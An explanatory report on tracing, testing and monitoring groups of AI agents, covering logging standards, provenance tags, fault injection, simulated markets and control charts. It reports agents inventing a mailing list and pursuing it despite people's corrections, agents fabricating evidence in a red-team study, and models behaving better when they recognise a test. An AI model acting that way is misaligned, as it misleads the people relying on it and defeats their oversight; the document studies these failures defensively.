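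This also partly solves the problem of clocks that disagree. If the chatbot sends its request at 10:00:05 and the booking agent's clock is eight seconds slow, the agent may log the arrival at 9:59:58. Sorting by time would then put the booking before the request. The short number shows the right order, because an operation cannot start before the one that called it. The number does not help when two agents worked in parallel and never called each other. If both used the same file, its version numbers can show the order, since an agent can read version 7 only after somebody has written it.

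The harness, rather than the language model, should copy the identifier, because the model could get a digit wrong or omit the identifier. If one component drops the header, the trace splits in two. The W3C specification covers web requests, so other protocols need their own rules for carrying the identifier. W3C warns that attackers can forge identifiers, so a match helps to find related records but does not prove who wrote them. Firms that want to combine their logs with those of other firms also face problems of trust and access.

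Trace Context is a standard in the strict sense, since W3C's members endorsed it after a consensus process. W3C (2024) has also published a draft of Level 2, which adds a flag to show that the trace identifier is random. Editors are working on *Trace Context Level 3*.

### Common names for the fields

Records that share a trace identifier can still be hard to compare, because suppliers may label the same information differently. One supplier's software might store a model's name under "model" and another's under "engine". OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the data that software produces about its own operation, has been writing conventions for generative AI to fix this.

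The conventions are useful but unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them "Development", and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in each of five successive versions, including conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. One version replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for only the old name would miss records that use the new one, so each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

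Some products already produce data in this form. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, notes that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sets many of the fields itself.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in an edition from before the move, covers part of the record in the table above. A span is the record of one operation. The document has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, for the conversation and for the data source. It records the model that the agent requested separately from the one that answered, such as `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`. This matters for shared-model dependence because agents that request a model by the same general name may get different versions of it.

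For calls to an agent, however, this edition always requires only two fields, the type of operation and the provider. A record can comply without an agent identifier if the software doesn't have one. The sample identifier resembles those of OpenAI's configured assistants. Each of these assistants can serve many conversations at once, so the identifier may not distinguish one running copy from another. The edition has no field for the responsible person or for what the agent inferred, and its data-source field does not show whether the agent changed the source. An organisation that adopts the conventions will have to add fields for this information itself.

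### An influence that travelled in a file

Trace identifiers travel in request headers, so they do not capture how agents affect one another through files. An episode from the AI Village shows how much a log can miss as a result. The village is a public experiment by the non-profit project AI Digest, in which agents from several companies share a group chat and each have a computer, email and a lasting memory. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four of them organised an event in San Francisco in June 2025.

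During the preparations, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

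Reid and colleagues argue that the agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real, and that this belief spread between them through the file, without any message. AI Digest's account suggests that it also spread by message, because o3 sent Sonnet an instruction. Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in to stop the search, while AI Digest writes that the agents finally gave up and recognised that the list had never existed.

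| Event | In a log of messages? | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 tells Sonnet to look up the list | Yes | Message |
| Sonnet creates an empty file | No | File write, with its size and author |
| Other agents find the file | Only if they mention it | File read |
| An agent stores the list's existence as a fact | No | Memory write |
| People say the list never existed | Yes | Message |
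| Opus builds a substitute from its mailbox | Only if it mentions it | Mailbox read and file write |

An investigator with only the messages would see o3's claim, the corrections and the continuing search, and might conclude that the agents were ignoring people. The file and memory records would show what else the agents were relying on. To judge how much the file mattered, the investigator would compare when each agent first opened it with when that agent joined the search.

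According to AI Digest's profile *o3*, the agent sent 7,357 messages and took 67,353 actions on its computer in 520 active hours in the village. Many of those actions must have been trivial, but a log of only messages would have left out about 90% of the combined total.

Shared storage is often the best place to record such influences. A file system log records every agent that opens a file, including agents that keep no usable log of their own, and timestamps every entry using the same clock. However, each agent needs its own credentials for the log to show which one opened the file.

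### Provenance tags

A provenance tag is a label that stays attached to a piece of data and shows where it came from. A file's tag might list the agent that made the file, the task's trace identifier, the sources used and whether anything has verified the file. When another agent reads the file, the software records the tag in that agent's log, which links the two tasks even though neither agent called the other. When that agent writes something new, the software adds the earlier sources to the new tag.

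In the AI Village, a tag on the 93-person file would have shown that Sonnet had created it minutes earlier without a source. Reid and colleagues suggest instructing agents to give verified material more weight than generated material. The storage software should write the tag, because an agent that makes up a mailing list can also make up where it came from.

Tagging outputs is harder when an agent combines sources. A language model that has read five documents can draw on any of them, so the only safe tag for its output lists all five, even if it used only one. After a few handoffs, nearly everything may seem to depend on nearly everything else. A cautious rule is to count an output as verified only if all its sources are verified, but a model can still misread good sources.

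Tags can be more precise if the model does not process the data directly. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which a planning agent writes a short program and a separate interpreter runs it. The interpreter tracks where each value came from at every step and can block it from reaching anyone who should not have it. The design suits tasks such as filling in forms better than summarising an argument.

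### NIST's measurement probes

A tag can show that a claim came with a source, but not whether the source supports it. Researchers in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory are working on ways to check this. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026), the slides from an April webinar, introduces automated checks that run inside an agent's workflow while it produces output.

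The researchers built a test system that answers questions from a fixed set of documents. It assesses the relevance of every passage, writes a report with citations and then runs the probes on each citation. In one sample, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote about in-memory computing from an introductory computer science textbook. Each probe gives a language model a claim, the passage it cites and strict criteria. The faithfulness probe checks whether the passage supports the claim. The completeness probe checks whether the claim keeps the passage's meaning, so that "suggests" does not become "proves". The sufficiency probe checks whether the passage is strong enough evidence for a claim that broad.

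NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, the project's web page, explains that the system stores each verdict with its reasons in an audit trail that other software can read. This lets a reviewer trace a sentence in the report to the evidence and its assessment. The researchers chose a task with a fixed set of documents partly because it has a verifiable right answer, unlike most work by groups of agents.

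The probes trace claims to documents rather than tracing one agent's effect on another, and they would not have caught the Sydney booking, which cited nothing. The judge is also a language model and may share the blind spots of the model it checks. Still, the completeness probe could be adapted to handoffs by treating what an agent received as the source and what it passed on as the claim. This might show which of the three agents dropped each constraint in the chain that turned a technical report into an advertisement.

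### How much to keep

Logs of full message content show what agents told one another but cost more to store and expose more private information. Metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, is cheaper and safer to keep but often can't explain a failure. For example, metadata would show that the booking agent received a message and bought a ticket, but not that the message lacked an airport. Structured handoffs allow a compromise, because a log can record which fields were empty without storing the contents of the others.

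Some of the storage is taken up by duplicate messages. A model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step, and OpenTelemetry has an optional field for that history. If an agent adds one message per step and logs the full history each time, a task of 100 steps stores 5,050 messages instead of 100. Storing each message once and referring to it by an identifier avoids this duplication. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry dropped an earlier approach, which recorded every message as a separate event, because long conversations produced large numbers of events that were hard to search.

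Another way to save space is to record only some tasks, but W3C warns that this can break traces. If five agents each keep a random tenth of their records, the chance that a given five-step chain is recorded in full is one in 100,000. The flag at the end of the trace header passes on the first agent's decision about whether to record, and if every agent follows it, the chance rises to one in ten. The flag does not help when one task writes a file and a separate task reads it, because the two tasks are sampled independently. At the same rate, the log would hold both tasks only one time in a hundred. It therefore makes sense to record every write to a shared resource, even if the organisation samples everything else.

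Some systems select which records to keep based on how a task turned out. This works for failures that appear immediately but can miss those that appear later. On the first day of the AI Village search, creating an empty file would have looked harmless, so a system that soon discarded records of uneventful tasks would have deleted that one.

A central log raises privacy concerns even if no data leaves the organisation, because it can bring together information that access rules keep apart, such as one employee's medical leave and another's salary. OpenTelemetry makes recording message content optional and warns that it is likely to include personal data, and W3C forbids personal data in trace headers. A reasonable arrangement is to let the engineers who run the system see the metadata and to keep content in a separate store, with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date. Agents should not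 have access to either store without a good reason, because they can affect one another through a log they read.

### Testing the log on a known episode

A log that looks thorough can still omit an important event, so it needs testing before anyone relies on it. Reid and colleagues suggest sampling completed work and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where somebody could have intervened. They propose measuring how accurate and confident the reviewers are, how long they take and which handoffs they miss.

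Accuracy is easiest to measure when someone already knows the answer. In such a test, an engineer can place an invented file in a copy of the system, let the agents work for a while, and give a reviewer only the log. The reviewer should be able to work out who created the file, which agents opened it, what they did as a result, and when it entered their memories. Repeating the test with one field removed from the log shows whether that field is worth recording. There should be at least one test for each kind of link on the interaction graph.

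A confident but wrong reviewer is a worse sign about the log than one who gives up, because it means the log supported a false explanation. The reviewer should be someone who did not build the system, since its builders can fill gaps in the log from memory without noticing.

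## Testing the assembled system before deployment

To find failures before deployment, an organisation can run the agents together in a test environment where they cannot do harm, give them realistic tasks, and compare the results with what each agent does alone.

### Comparing the agents alone and together

Testers should first write down which outcomes count as failures, such as a ticket from the wrong city or an invoice paid twice. If they wait until they have read the transcripts, they can mistake almost any odd exchange for a failure and overlook serious ones. A program can check some outcomes reliably, for example by comparing the final booking with the request. Other outcomes have to be read, and many teams use a language model as the judge. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) advises testing the judge against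 human reviewers, and retesting it whenever the tasks, the models or the connections between agents change.

Each agent does its own part of a fixed set of tasks, using the correct inputs it would receive if the other agents made no mistakes. The whole system then does the same tasks with the models, instructions and tools it will have in deployment. Rewording an agent's instructions or giving it a new tool in effect makes it a different agent, so earlier results may no longer apply.

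Testers should compare the assembled system's success rate with the rate predicted from each agent's performance alone. Suppose three agents work in a chain and each is right 95% of the time alone. If their errors are unrelated and no agent corrects another's, the chain should succeed about 86% of the time, or on 171 of 200 tasks. If it succeeds on only 150, interaction is the likely explanation, because the shortfall is 21 tasks and chance usually moves the total by only about five. If it succeeds on 185, the agents are probably correcting one another's errors. A tester who compared 75% with 95% would attribute the whole gap to interaction, although the agents' individual error rates account for nearly half of it.

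A single run of each task is not enough. If a system succeeds on a task 90% of the time, two identical runs will give different results 18% of the time, so a task that passes when the system runs alone and fails when it runs with others may reflect only chance. Running the same system twice under the same conditions shows how often its results differ by chance, and only differences beyond that level need explaining.

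It also helps to test a single agent on the entire job to see whether using several is worthwhile. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, cite a case in which it was not. On a set of risky coding tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a centrally coordinated group.

### Adding agents and realism in stages

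Reid and colleagues' 2025 report proposes four stages. Simplified simulations come first and give early clues about how the agents coordinate. A sandbox then adds realistic conditions but keeps the system cut off from the outside world. Next, a pilot does real work on a small scale under closer human supervision. The last stage is full deployment with monitoring. If a result conflicts with one from an earlier stage, the testers should find out why before moving on.

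The extra supervisors in a pilot can hide coordination problems that return when the supervisors leave, as the report mentions in a footnote. One remedy is to log every human correction during the pilot and count it as a system failure, even if the customer got the right result.

Testers should also increase the number of agents in steps, because some failures appear only above a certain number. In the shared-server simulation described earlier, two agents requesting the maximum of 8 units each stay within the server's capacity of 20, but a third doing the same overloads it. Repeating the test with only two agents would never reveal this failure.

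### Injecting faults

Testers cause rare faults deliberately, because waiting for them to occur wastes runs. In fault injection, software placed between the agents delays a reply, alters a message or removes an agent, and keeps everything else the same as in a matching run without the fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into messages between agents and into their calls to models and tools. The tool marks the affected step in the trace, so an analyst can compare the two runs and see where they differ.

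*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists common faults and how a sound system should respond to them. The table pairs four of these faults with signs that they are spreading.

| Fault | How to cause it | Sound response | Sign of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reply | Hold back one agent's answer | The coordinating agent retries, then escalates | Retries pile up and slow the other agents |
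| Missing agent | Make it crash during a task | The coordinator reassigns the task | Another agent invents the missing result |
| False content | Insert a wrong fact | A checking agent rejects it | Later agents repeat it as established |
| Malformed message | Break the required format | The receiver returns an error | The receiver guesses what was meant |

The system contains a fault if the damage stops at the agent that received it. Testers can measure this by counting the agents whose actions differ from those in the run without the fault. The system recovers if the fault changes intermediate steps but the final result is still right. The time and money spent on recovery are then worth recording. The system amplifies the fault if the damage grows. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads one figure. The testers add up the unnecessary materials, overtime and shipping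 that other agents then order, and they time how long a manager takes to trace the crisis back to that figure.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into systems of agents working on 100 tasks, including online shopping and software repair. They tested each task with three models and three arrangements of agents, under one clean condition and six faulted ones, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 18,900 runs. The fault reached its target in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those failed.

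Some of those runs would have failed anyway, so Zhou and colleagues also looked only at faulted runs whose clean counterpart had succeeded. About 97% of these failed when the agents worked in a chain or under a supervisor, compared with 37% to 62%, depending on the model, in a "flat" arrangement. The flat arrangement was the same chain with a second route that carried the evidence straight to the deciding agent, and five of the six faults affected only the first route. The sixth, a lost request, occurred before the routes divided, and there the flat arrangement made almost no difference. The result therefore shows the value of a second route that the fault doesn't affect, but it is little evidence about flat organisation in general. In a smaller follow-up, the fault reached every route, and all 18 runs failed in both the chain and the flat arrangement.

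Whether agents recover from a fault also depends on when it occurs. In one group of tasks, agents browsed a shop's administration pages and could revisit them. Of 110 runs that lost a result during browsing, 82 later received the table they needed, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs that didn't receive the table failed. When the same runs instead lost the final handoff, after browsing had ended, none succeeded.

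A fifth of the failures with complete records showed no immediate symptoms. The proportion was 76.2% for messages that arrived with content missing, while messages lost at the final handoff always produced a visible symptom. A test that injects only crashes and timeouts will therefore miss most of the failures without immediate symptoms. These figures also depend on what counts as failure. In one example, a run with a correct final answer was counted as a failure because the evidence for the answer was incomplete.

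Changing the model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, whereas changing to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports a similar result for agents whose tools fail. When tools failed, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. Neither experiment included the strongest models now available, which may cope better.

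### How many clean runs are enough

If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* shows that after *n* clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 30 clean runs rule out rates above about 10%, and about 3,000 clean runs rule out rates above one in 1,000. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to rule out rates above one in 1,000.

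The rule helps in reading small experiments. In one of the simulations described earlier, two agents failed to develop a secret code in all ten runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut is slightly too high for so few runs.)

Even one in 1,000 may be too many. A system that handles 10,000 tasks a day at that rate fails ten times a day.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real work. If a tester runs 30 tasks 100 times each, and failure depends mainly on the task, the 3,000 runs provide little more information than running each task once. Zhou and colleagues allowed for this by calculating their margins of error from the variation between tasks.

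Fault injection can reduce the number of test runs needed to estimate a failure rate. Suppose the logs show that a booking agent receives an incomplete request one time in 100. If testers inject 30 incomplete requests and the agent handles all of them properly, it probably mishandles fewer than one in ten. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than about one failure in 1,000 tasks. Reaching the same result without injection would take about 3,000 runs. This estimate covers only failures that begin with an incomplete request, and it depends on the logs accurately reflecting how common those requests are.

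To allow for the difference between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. With a factor of five, a simulated rate of 0.2% becomes 1%. They give no formula for choosing the factor, so it remains a judgement. The factor also has no effect when no failures were observed, because the simulated rate is zero, so in that case it makes more sense to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate.

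### Choosing which combinations to test

Twenty agents make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Giving every pair its own 3,000 runs would take 570,000 runs, and doing the same for every triple would take another 3.42 million. There are more than a million possible groups of two or more agents.

The interaction graph eliminates many of these pairs. If each of the twenty agents exchanges messages or shares a resource with only three others, 30 pairs remain. Testers should add any pair in which one agent checks the other and both run on the same model, since the graph doesn't show shared weaknesses. They should also test larger groups together where several agents draw on one limited resource. They can then order the tests by possible damage, starting with agents that can spend money or delete data and with jobs that only one agent can do.

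If each of the twenty agents might be running an old or a new version, there are about a million possible line-ups. Eight well-chosen line-ups are enough to test every pair of agents in all four combinations of old and new. Software testers have used this method for decades. It can miss problems that occur only when three particular versions run together, and each line-up still needs repeated runs.

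Testers can also search for combinations nobody thought of by fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of unusual inputs and favouring those that lead a program into new behaviour. *FLARE* (2026) applies this technique to multi-agent systems. The paper found no earlier work that formally describes the full range of what such a system can do. Without that description, testers can count the new behaviours a fuzzer finds but cannot tell what share of all possible behaviours remains undiscovered.

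### Simulated markets and towns

Simulated economies let testers watch many agents deal with one another from first contact to payment. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The businesses were fictional restaurants and building contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times.

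Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as a plate of flautas and live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the average price was $11 and the agent paid $10, the customer gained $12. If there was no music, the customer lost the $10. Because the researchers had written all the data, they could calculate the highest possible total gain and measure how far the agents fell short of it.

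The simulation revealed a bias towards the first offer received, which a simpler test would have missed. When three identical businesses appeared in a list of search results, leading models such as GPT-4.1 chose each about equally often. But when proposals arrived one after another, every model favoured the first, generally choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. This doesn't harm the customer if the offers are equally good, but it can if a better one arrives later. Showing agents 100 search results instead of three reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early offers from unsuitable businesses contributed to the drop.

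A successor study, Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), moved from a simulated market to a working platform. Researchers attacked an internal network of more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents posted in forums, sent messages and traded, and they had built up weeks of history. One harmful message reached all six agents in a test group and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. A false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents made up supporting evidence. A later Microsoft article describes the harmful message passing through more than 100 agents, but the original account gives six agents and more than 100 model calls.

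Other recent simulations differ mainly in what testers can check. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) follows 100 agents for 26 simulated weeks and records every transaction in a ledger. Money cannot appear or vanish, so an auditor can trace a shortage to the trades that caused it. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeats a classic economics experiment in which buyers and sellers call out prices. The agents' prices settled towards the competitive level less well than those in human markets. *Market-Bench* (2026) found that a few of its agents took most of the gains, but it used a single configuration of 20 agents, eight kinds of goods and six time steps, so the concentration could come from either the agents or the rules of that market.

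### What the benchmarks cover

An organisation might want to use an existing benchmark, a fixed set of tests with a scoring method, instead of building its own. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent safety published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine focus on multi-agent risks, the most for any of the ten kinds of risk in the review.

The nine benchmarks cover less than their number suggests. All of them run in sandboxes and give the agents a limited set of tools, and none tests whether failures cascade from agent to agent in a system doing real work. Six measure only safety, so a system that refused every task could score well. The benchmarks can still help testers decide where to look. AgentLeak, which measures leaks of private data, found that checking only the final output missed 41.7% of violations, because much of the data leaked in messages between agents.

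The review ran twelve models through four benchmarks and compared the rankings to see whether the benchmarks agree. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four random rankings would produce on average. A good rank on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a good rank on another. The disagreement does not show that any of the benchmarks is wrong, because they measured different things, such as refusing harmful requests and resisting instructions hidden in data. None of the four was a multi-agent benchmark, and it is still unknown whether multi-agent benchmarks agree with one another.

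### Why a clean result may not carry over

The type of test can change how risky even a single chatbot appears, and tests of groups of agents can mislead in more ways. In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) tested applications with fixed prompts, with people trying to break them, and with people using them normally. Reviewers scored the risk from 0 to 10. A travel planner scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 3.06 in normal use, while a meal planner scored 6.30 and 3.56. The fixed prompts therefore understated the travel planner's risk in normal use and overstated the meal planner's.

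Agents with memories change as they work, but the agents in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from earlier purchases. Longer simulations help capture these changes, as does starting from a copy of the memories agents built up in a pilot. However, running enough long simulations is expensive. A simulated half-year counts as one independent run, however many transactions it contains, so 30 runs without a collapse would still be consistent with a collapse rate of 10%.

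The outside agents a system interacts with change when a supplier updates its agent or a customer uses an unfamiliar one. Testers can reserve some types of agent for the final test, to see how the system handles types it did not encounter during development. They can also repeat the main tests after each update they learn about. But some updates will go unannounced, and joint tests with other companies can cover only those that agree to take part.

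Simulated partners are often too much alike, especially when one model plays every role. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 trade coffee beans with itself for 1,000 rounds, and neither side ever accepted a loss. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts the rate of losses below 0.3%, but only against that kind of partner. When the buyers used a wide variety of odd bargaining strategies, the seller sometimes sold at a loss. A score for repeated phrasing across conversations fell from 0.85 to 0.47, so the original rounds were much more alike. Because the strategies were designed to exploit the seller, they show that losses can happen, but not how often ordinary buyers would cause them.

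The obvious remedy is to test the system with several models, simple rule-based programs, recorded messages from real customers and some live people. However, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) warns that the choice of models can systematically bias a simulation, citing evidence that models with stronger reasoning negotiate in more varied ways without becoming more like people.

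A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in deployment. If so, 3,000 clean runs show only how it behaves when it suspects a test. Testers can remove clues by using real past tasks, with believable names and untidy data. They can then mix test transcripts with transcripts from the pilot and ask another model to tell them apart. If it succeeds much more than half the time, the clues are still there. A result no better than guessing is only mildly reassuring, since the agents under test may notice something that the other model missed. Testers can also compare failure rates on similar tasks in the sandbox and the pilot, although other differences between the two settings could also cause a gap.

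## Spotting a change in collective behaviour while the system runs

A group of agents keeps changing after pre-deployment tests, so its behaviour can shift without anyone deciding to change it. A monitor compares the group's current behaviour with a baseline of its past behaviour and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than ordinary variation would explain.

An organisation needs to monitor its agents' average behaviour as well as each agent separately, because separate monitoring can miss a small change that all of them share. Suppose twenty agents fluctuate independently, and each shifts in the same direction by one standard deviation, the typical size of its ordinary fluctuations. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off for any given agent only 2.3% of the time. The average of all twenty fluctuates much less than any single agent, so the same shift moves it by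 about 4.5 of its own standard deviations, and an alarm set at three of those would go off 93% of the time. Separate alarms are better at detecting a large change in one agent. If one agent shifts by four standard deviations and the others don't change, its own alarm goes off 84% of the time and the alarm on the average only about 2%.

### From answers to a single point

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a way to monitor a whole group of agents. A control chart is a graph of one measurement over time, with limits that mark its usual range. Walter Shewhart developed these charts in the 1920s for factories, where the measurement might be the width of a bolt. A group of agents has no obvious single measurement to plot, so most of the method is a procedure for reducing the agents' many answers to one number.

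The monitor asks each of *N* agents the same *M* questions at regular intervals. A travel company might ask its agents which airport they would book from if a customer had not named one. Agents can answer differently each time, so the monitor can ask each question several times.

An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of *p* numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The monitor averages the lists for repeated answers to the same question. For agent *n* at time *t*, this gives a table *X*(*n*, *t*) with *M* rows, one per question, and *p* columns.

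The next step measures how far apart any two tables are:

*D* = ‖*X*(*n*, *t*) − *X*(*n′*, *t′*)‖ / *M*

Here *n′* and *t′* can be any agent and time, so the formula can compare two agents at the same moment or one agent at two moments. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. If there are two questions, and an agent's answer to one moves from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) while its answer to the other stays the same, the squares add up to 0.40. The square root is 0.63, and *D* is half that, 0.32.

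Five agents questioned 100 times produce 500 tables and 124,750 distances, too many for a person to read. The monitor therefore gives each agent a position ψ(*n*, *t*) at each time, choosing the positions that minimise the sum of the squared differences between their distances and the values of *D*. This technique, multidimensional scaling, can also reconstruct a rough map of a country from a table of distances between its towns.

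A similar step reduces the whole group to one point per time. The monitor calculates Δ(*t*, *t′*), the difference between the agents' positions at times *t* and *t′*. It then arranges the times along a line, placing those when the group was in a similar state close together. The place of time *t* on the line is φ(*t*), the number plotted on the chart. The 500 tables in the example are now 100 numbers.

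An unusual value of φ(*t*) shows that the group's answers have changed, but not which agent or question is responsible. The organisation should keep the original tables so that an analyst can look for both. Questioning could also change agents that remember conversations, so it is safer to question copies of them or to switch off writing to memory during questioning.

The method works only if somebody can question the agents, which is often impossible when they belong to different organisations. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a tool for ongoing measurement of open populations of agents that write in a shared space. The observer may have an incomplete history and see only part of the content.

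### Choosing the questions

The monitor can detect only changes that affect the answers to its questions. For example, agents in the AI Village searched for a mailing list that didn't exist. Questions written in advance would probably not have mentioned the list, and the answers to other questions might not have changed.

*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) develops the step that gives each agent a position, and its main example shows that the results depend heavily on which questions the agents are asked. Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents, each of which answered as a particular member of the US Congress, using that person's posts on Twitter. They then compared the agents' answers at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. For questions about public health, the size of the shifts was related to how close they were to April 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic.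 Chance alone would produce a relationship that strong only about 1.4% of the time. The figure was 11% for general politics and 96% for sweets and chocolate, both too high to rule out chance.

The questions about sweets were a control. If the answers on all three topics had shifted together, the cause would more likely have been something unrelated to public health, such as a fault in the measurement. A company can include similar control questions on topics that its agents' work should not affect.

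Asking many questions takes a lot of computing. Bridgeford and Helm put 100 questions to each agent 25 times, which produced 247,500 answers per topic and date and took about three hours on one high-end processor. Asking less often makes the results less reliable. In simulations similar to the Congress example, their test for a change in a single agent gave false positives 5% to 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They accepted this because correcting it would have required four times as much computing.

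### Setting the alarm band

To set the limits, Helm and colleagues calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the chart's values over a reference period. The alarm goes off at time *t* if φ(*t*) is below μ − *k*σ or above μ + *k*σ, where the operator chooses *k*. If the mean is 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.05 and *k* is 3, the band runs from 0.05 to 0.35, and a reading of 0.38 raises an alarm.

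A larger *k* gives fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real change. The table shows this trade-off for independent, normally distributed readings when the operator knows the true mean and standard deviation.

| *k* | Readings outside the band when nothing has changed | Readings per false alarm | Average readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Average readings to detect a shift of two |
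|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.55% | 22 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 370 | 44 | 6 |

With one reading an hour, *k* = 3 gives a false alarm about every 15 days, and *k* = 2 gives about one a day. Even the lower rate may be a nuisance if real changes are rare. If a real change happens every 1,000 hours, there are about 2.7 false alarms for each one with *k* = 3, and about 45 with *k* = 2.

False alarms also increase with the number of charts. If twenty agents each had a separate chart with *k* = 3, at least one chart would give a false alarm about every 19 hours. Adding alarm rules also increases false alarms. NIST's handbook chapter *Process or Product Monitoring and Control* describes a popular set of rules that also respond to patterns inside the band, such as eight readings in a row on the same side of the mean. These detect gradual trends sooner, but false alarms rise to about one in every 92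 readings.

The operator has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from a reference period, and a short period gives poor estimates. Helm and colleagues derive the exact false-alarm rate for a reference period of *w* readings. It is the probability that a value from Student's *t* distribution with *w* − 1 degrees of freedom lies further from zero than *k*√(*w* / (*w* + 1)). With *k* = 3, the rate is about one false alarm in 320 readings when *w* is 200, and one in 115 when *w* is 20.

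### When readings depend on one another

All these figures assume that each reading is independent of the one before. Readings from agents with memories are seldom independent, because the agents retain most of what they had stored an hour earlier.

Correlation between successive readings can make the band much too narrow. Many charts estimate the standard deviation from the differences between successive readings, which are small when each reading resembles the last. If successive readings have a correlation of *c*, the estimate is about √(1 − *c*) times the true value. With a correlation of 0.75, the estimate is half the true value, so a band meant to extend three standard deviations from the mean extends only 1.5, and about 13% of readings fall outside it even when nothing has changed. *Autocorrelation in Process Data*, from the statistical software company SAS, shows this happening with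 measurements from a chemical process.

Helm and colleagues avoid that error by using the ordinary standard deviation. However, a similar error occurs if the group's behaviour varies slowly and the reference period is too short to cover its full range.

Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, calculated that correlation between successive readings makes false alarms rarer on average but real shifts slower to detect, even when the chart uses the true standard deviation. Adjusting the band to restore the usual false-alarm rate removed most of this disadvantage when the correlation was 0.6 or less. At 0.9, the chart was still considerably slower than one with independent readings.

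The problem also affects monitors of who communicates with whom. *Monitoring dynamic networks* (Yu, Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 such monitors on simulated networks. When half of the connections carried over from one time step to the next, most of the monitors raised at least one alarm in 20% to 50% of the 50-step runs in which nothing had changed. A chart that averages one false alarm per 370 readings would raise one in about 13% of such runs.

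The figure of one in 370 is therefore a poor guide for a real system. It is better to run the chart on a period that people have examined and found normal, count the alarms, and adjust *k* until the rate is acceptable. The rate should then be checked on a separate normal period, because a band tuned to one period will fit that period unusually well.

### What the experiments found

Helm and colleagues tested their chart on five agents that could learn from one another. The test used 50 questions, 40 with fixed answers and 10 with answers that changed from time to time. Each agent began with a fifth of the answers in its memory. At each step it asked another agent five questions, which was its only way to learn new answers.

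The agents had to keep learning to stay accurate. When they kept the first answer they stored, accuracy on the changing questions soon fell to about 20%, no better than chance. When they gave more weight to recent answers, accuracy stayed substantially higher, but the group's position on the chart kept moving. The remaining tests used this second kind of agent.

| Test | Agents | What produced the answers | Result |
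|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or moving baseline, no harmful agent | 5 | GPT-4o mini | Repeated false alarms with the fixed baseline, few with the moving one |
| One agent turns harmful, suddenly or gradually; moving baseline | 5 | GPT-4o mini | Clear alarms for the sudden change, few for the gradual one |
| No harmful agent, a faster change or a slower one; 100 runs of each | 5 | Stand-in program | Fewer alarms for the slower change at every value of *k* tried |
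| Gradual change in larger groups; 30 runs with harmful agents and 30 without | 100 to 100,000 | Stand-in program | Harm sometimes spread widely without extra alarms |

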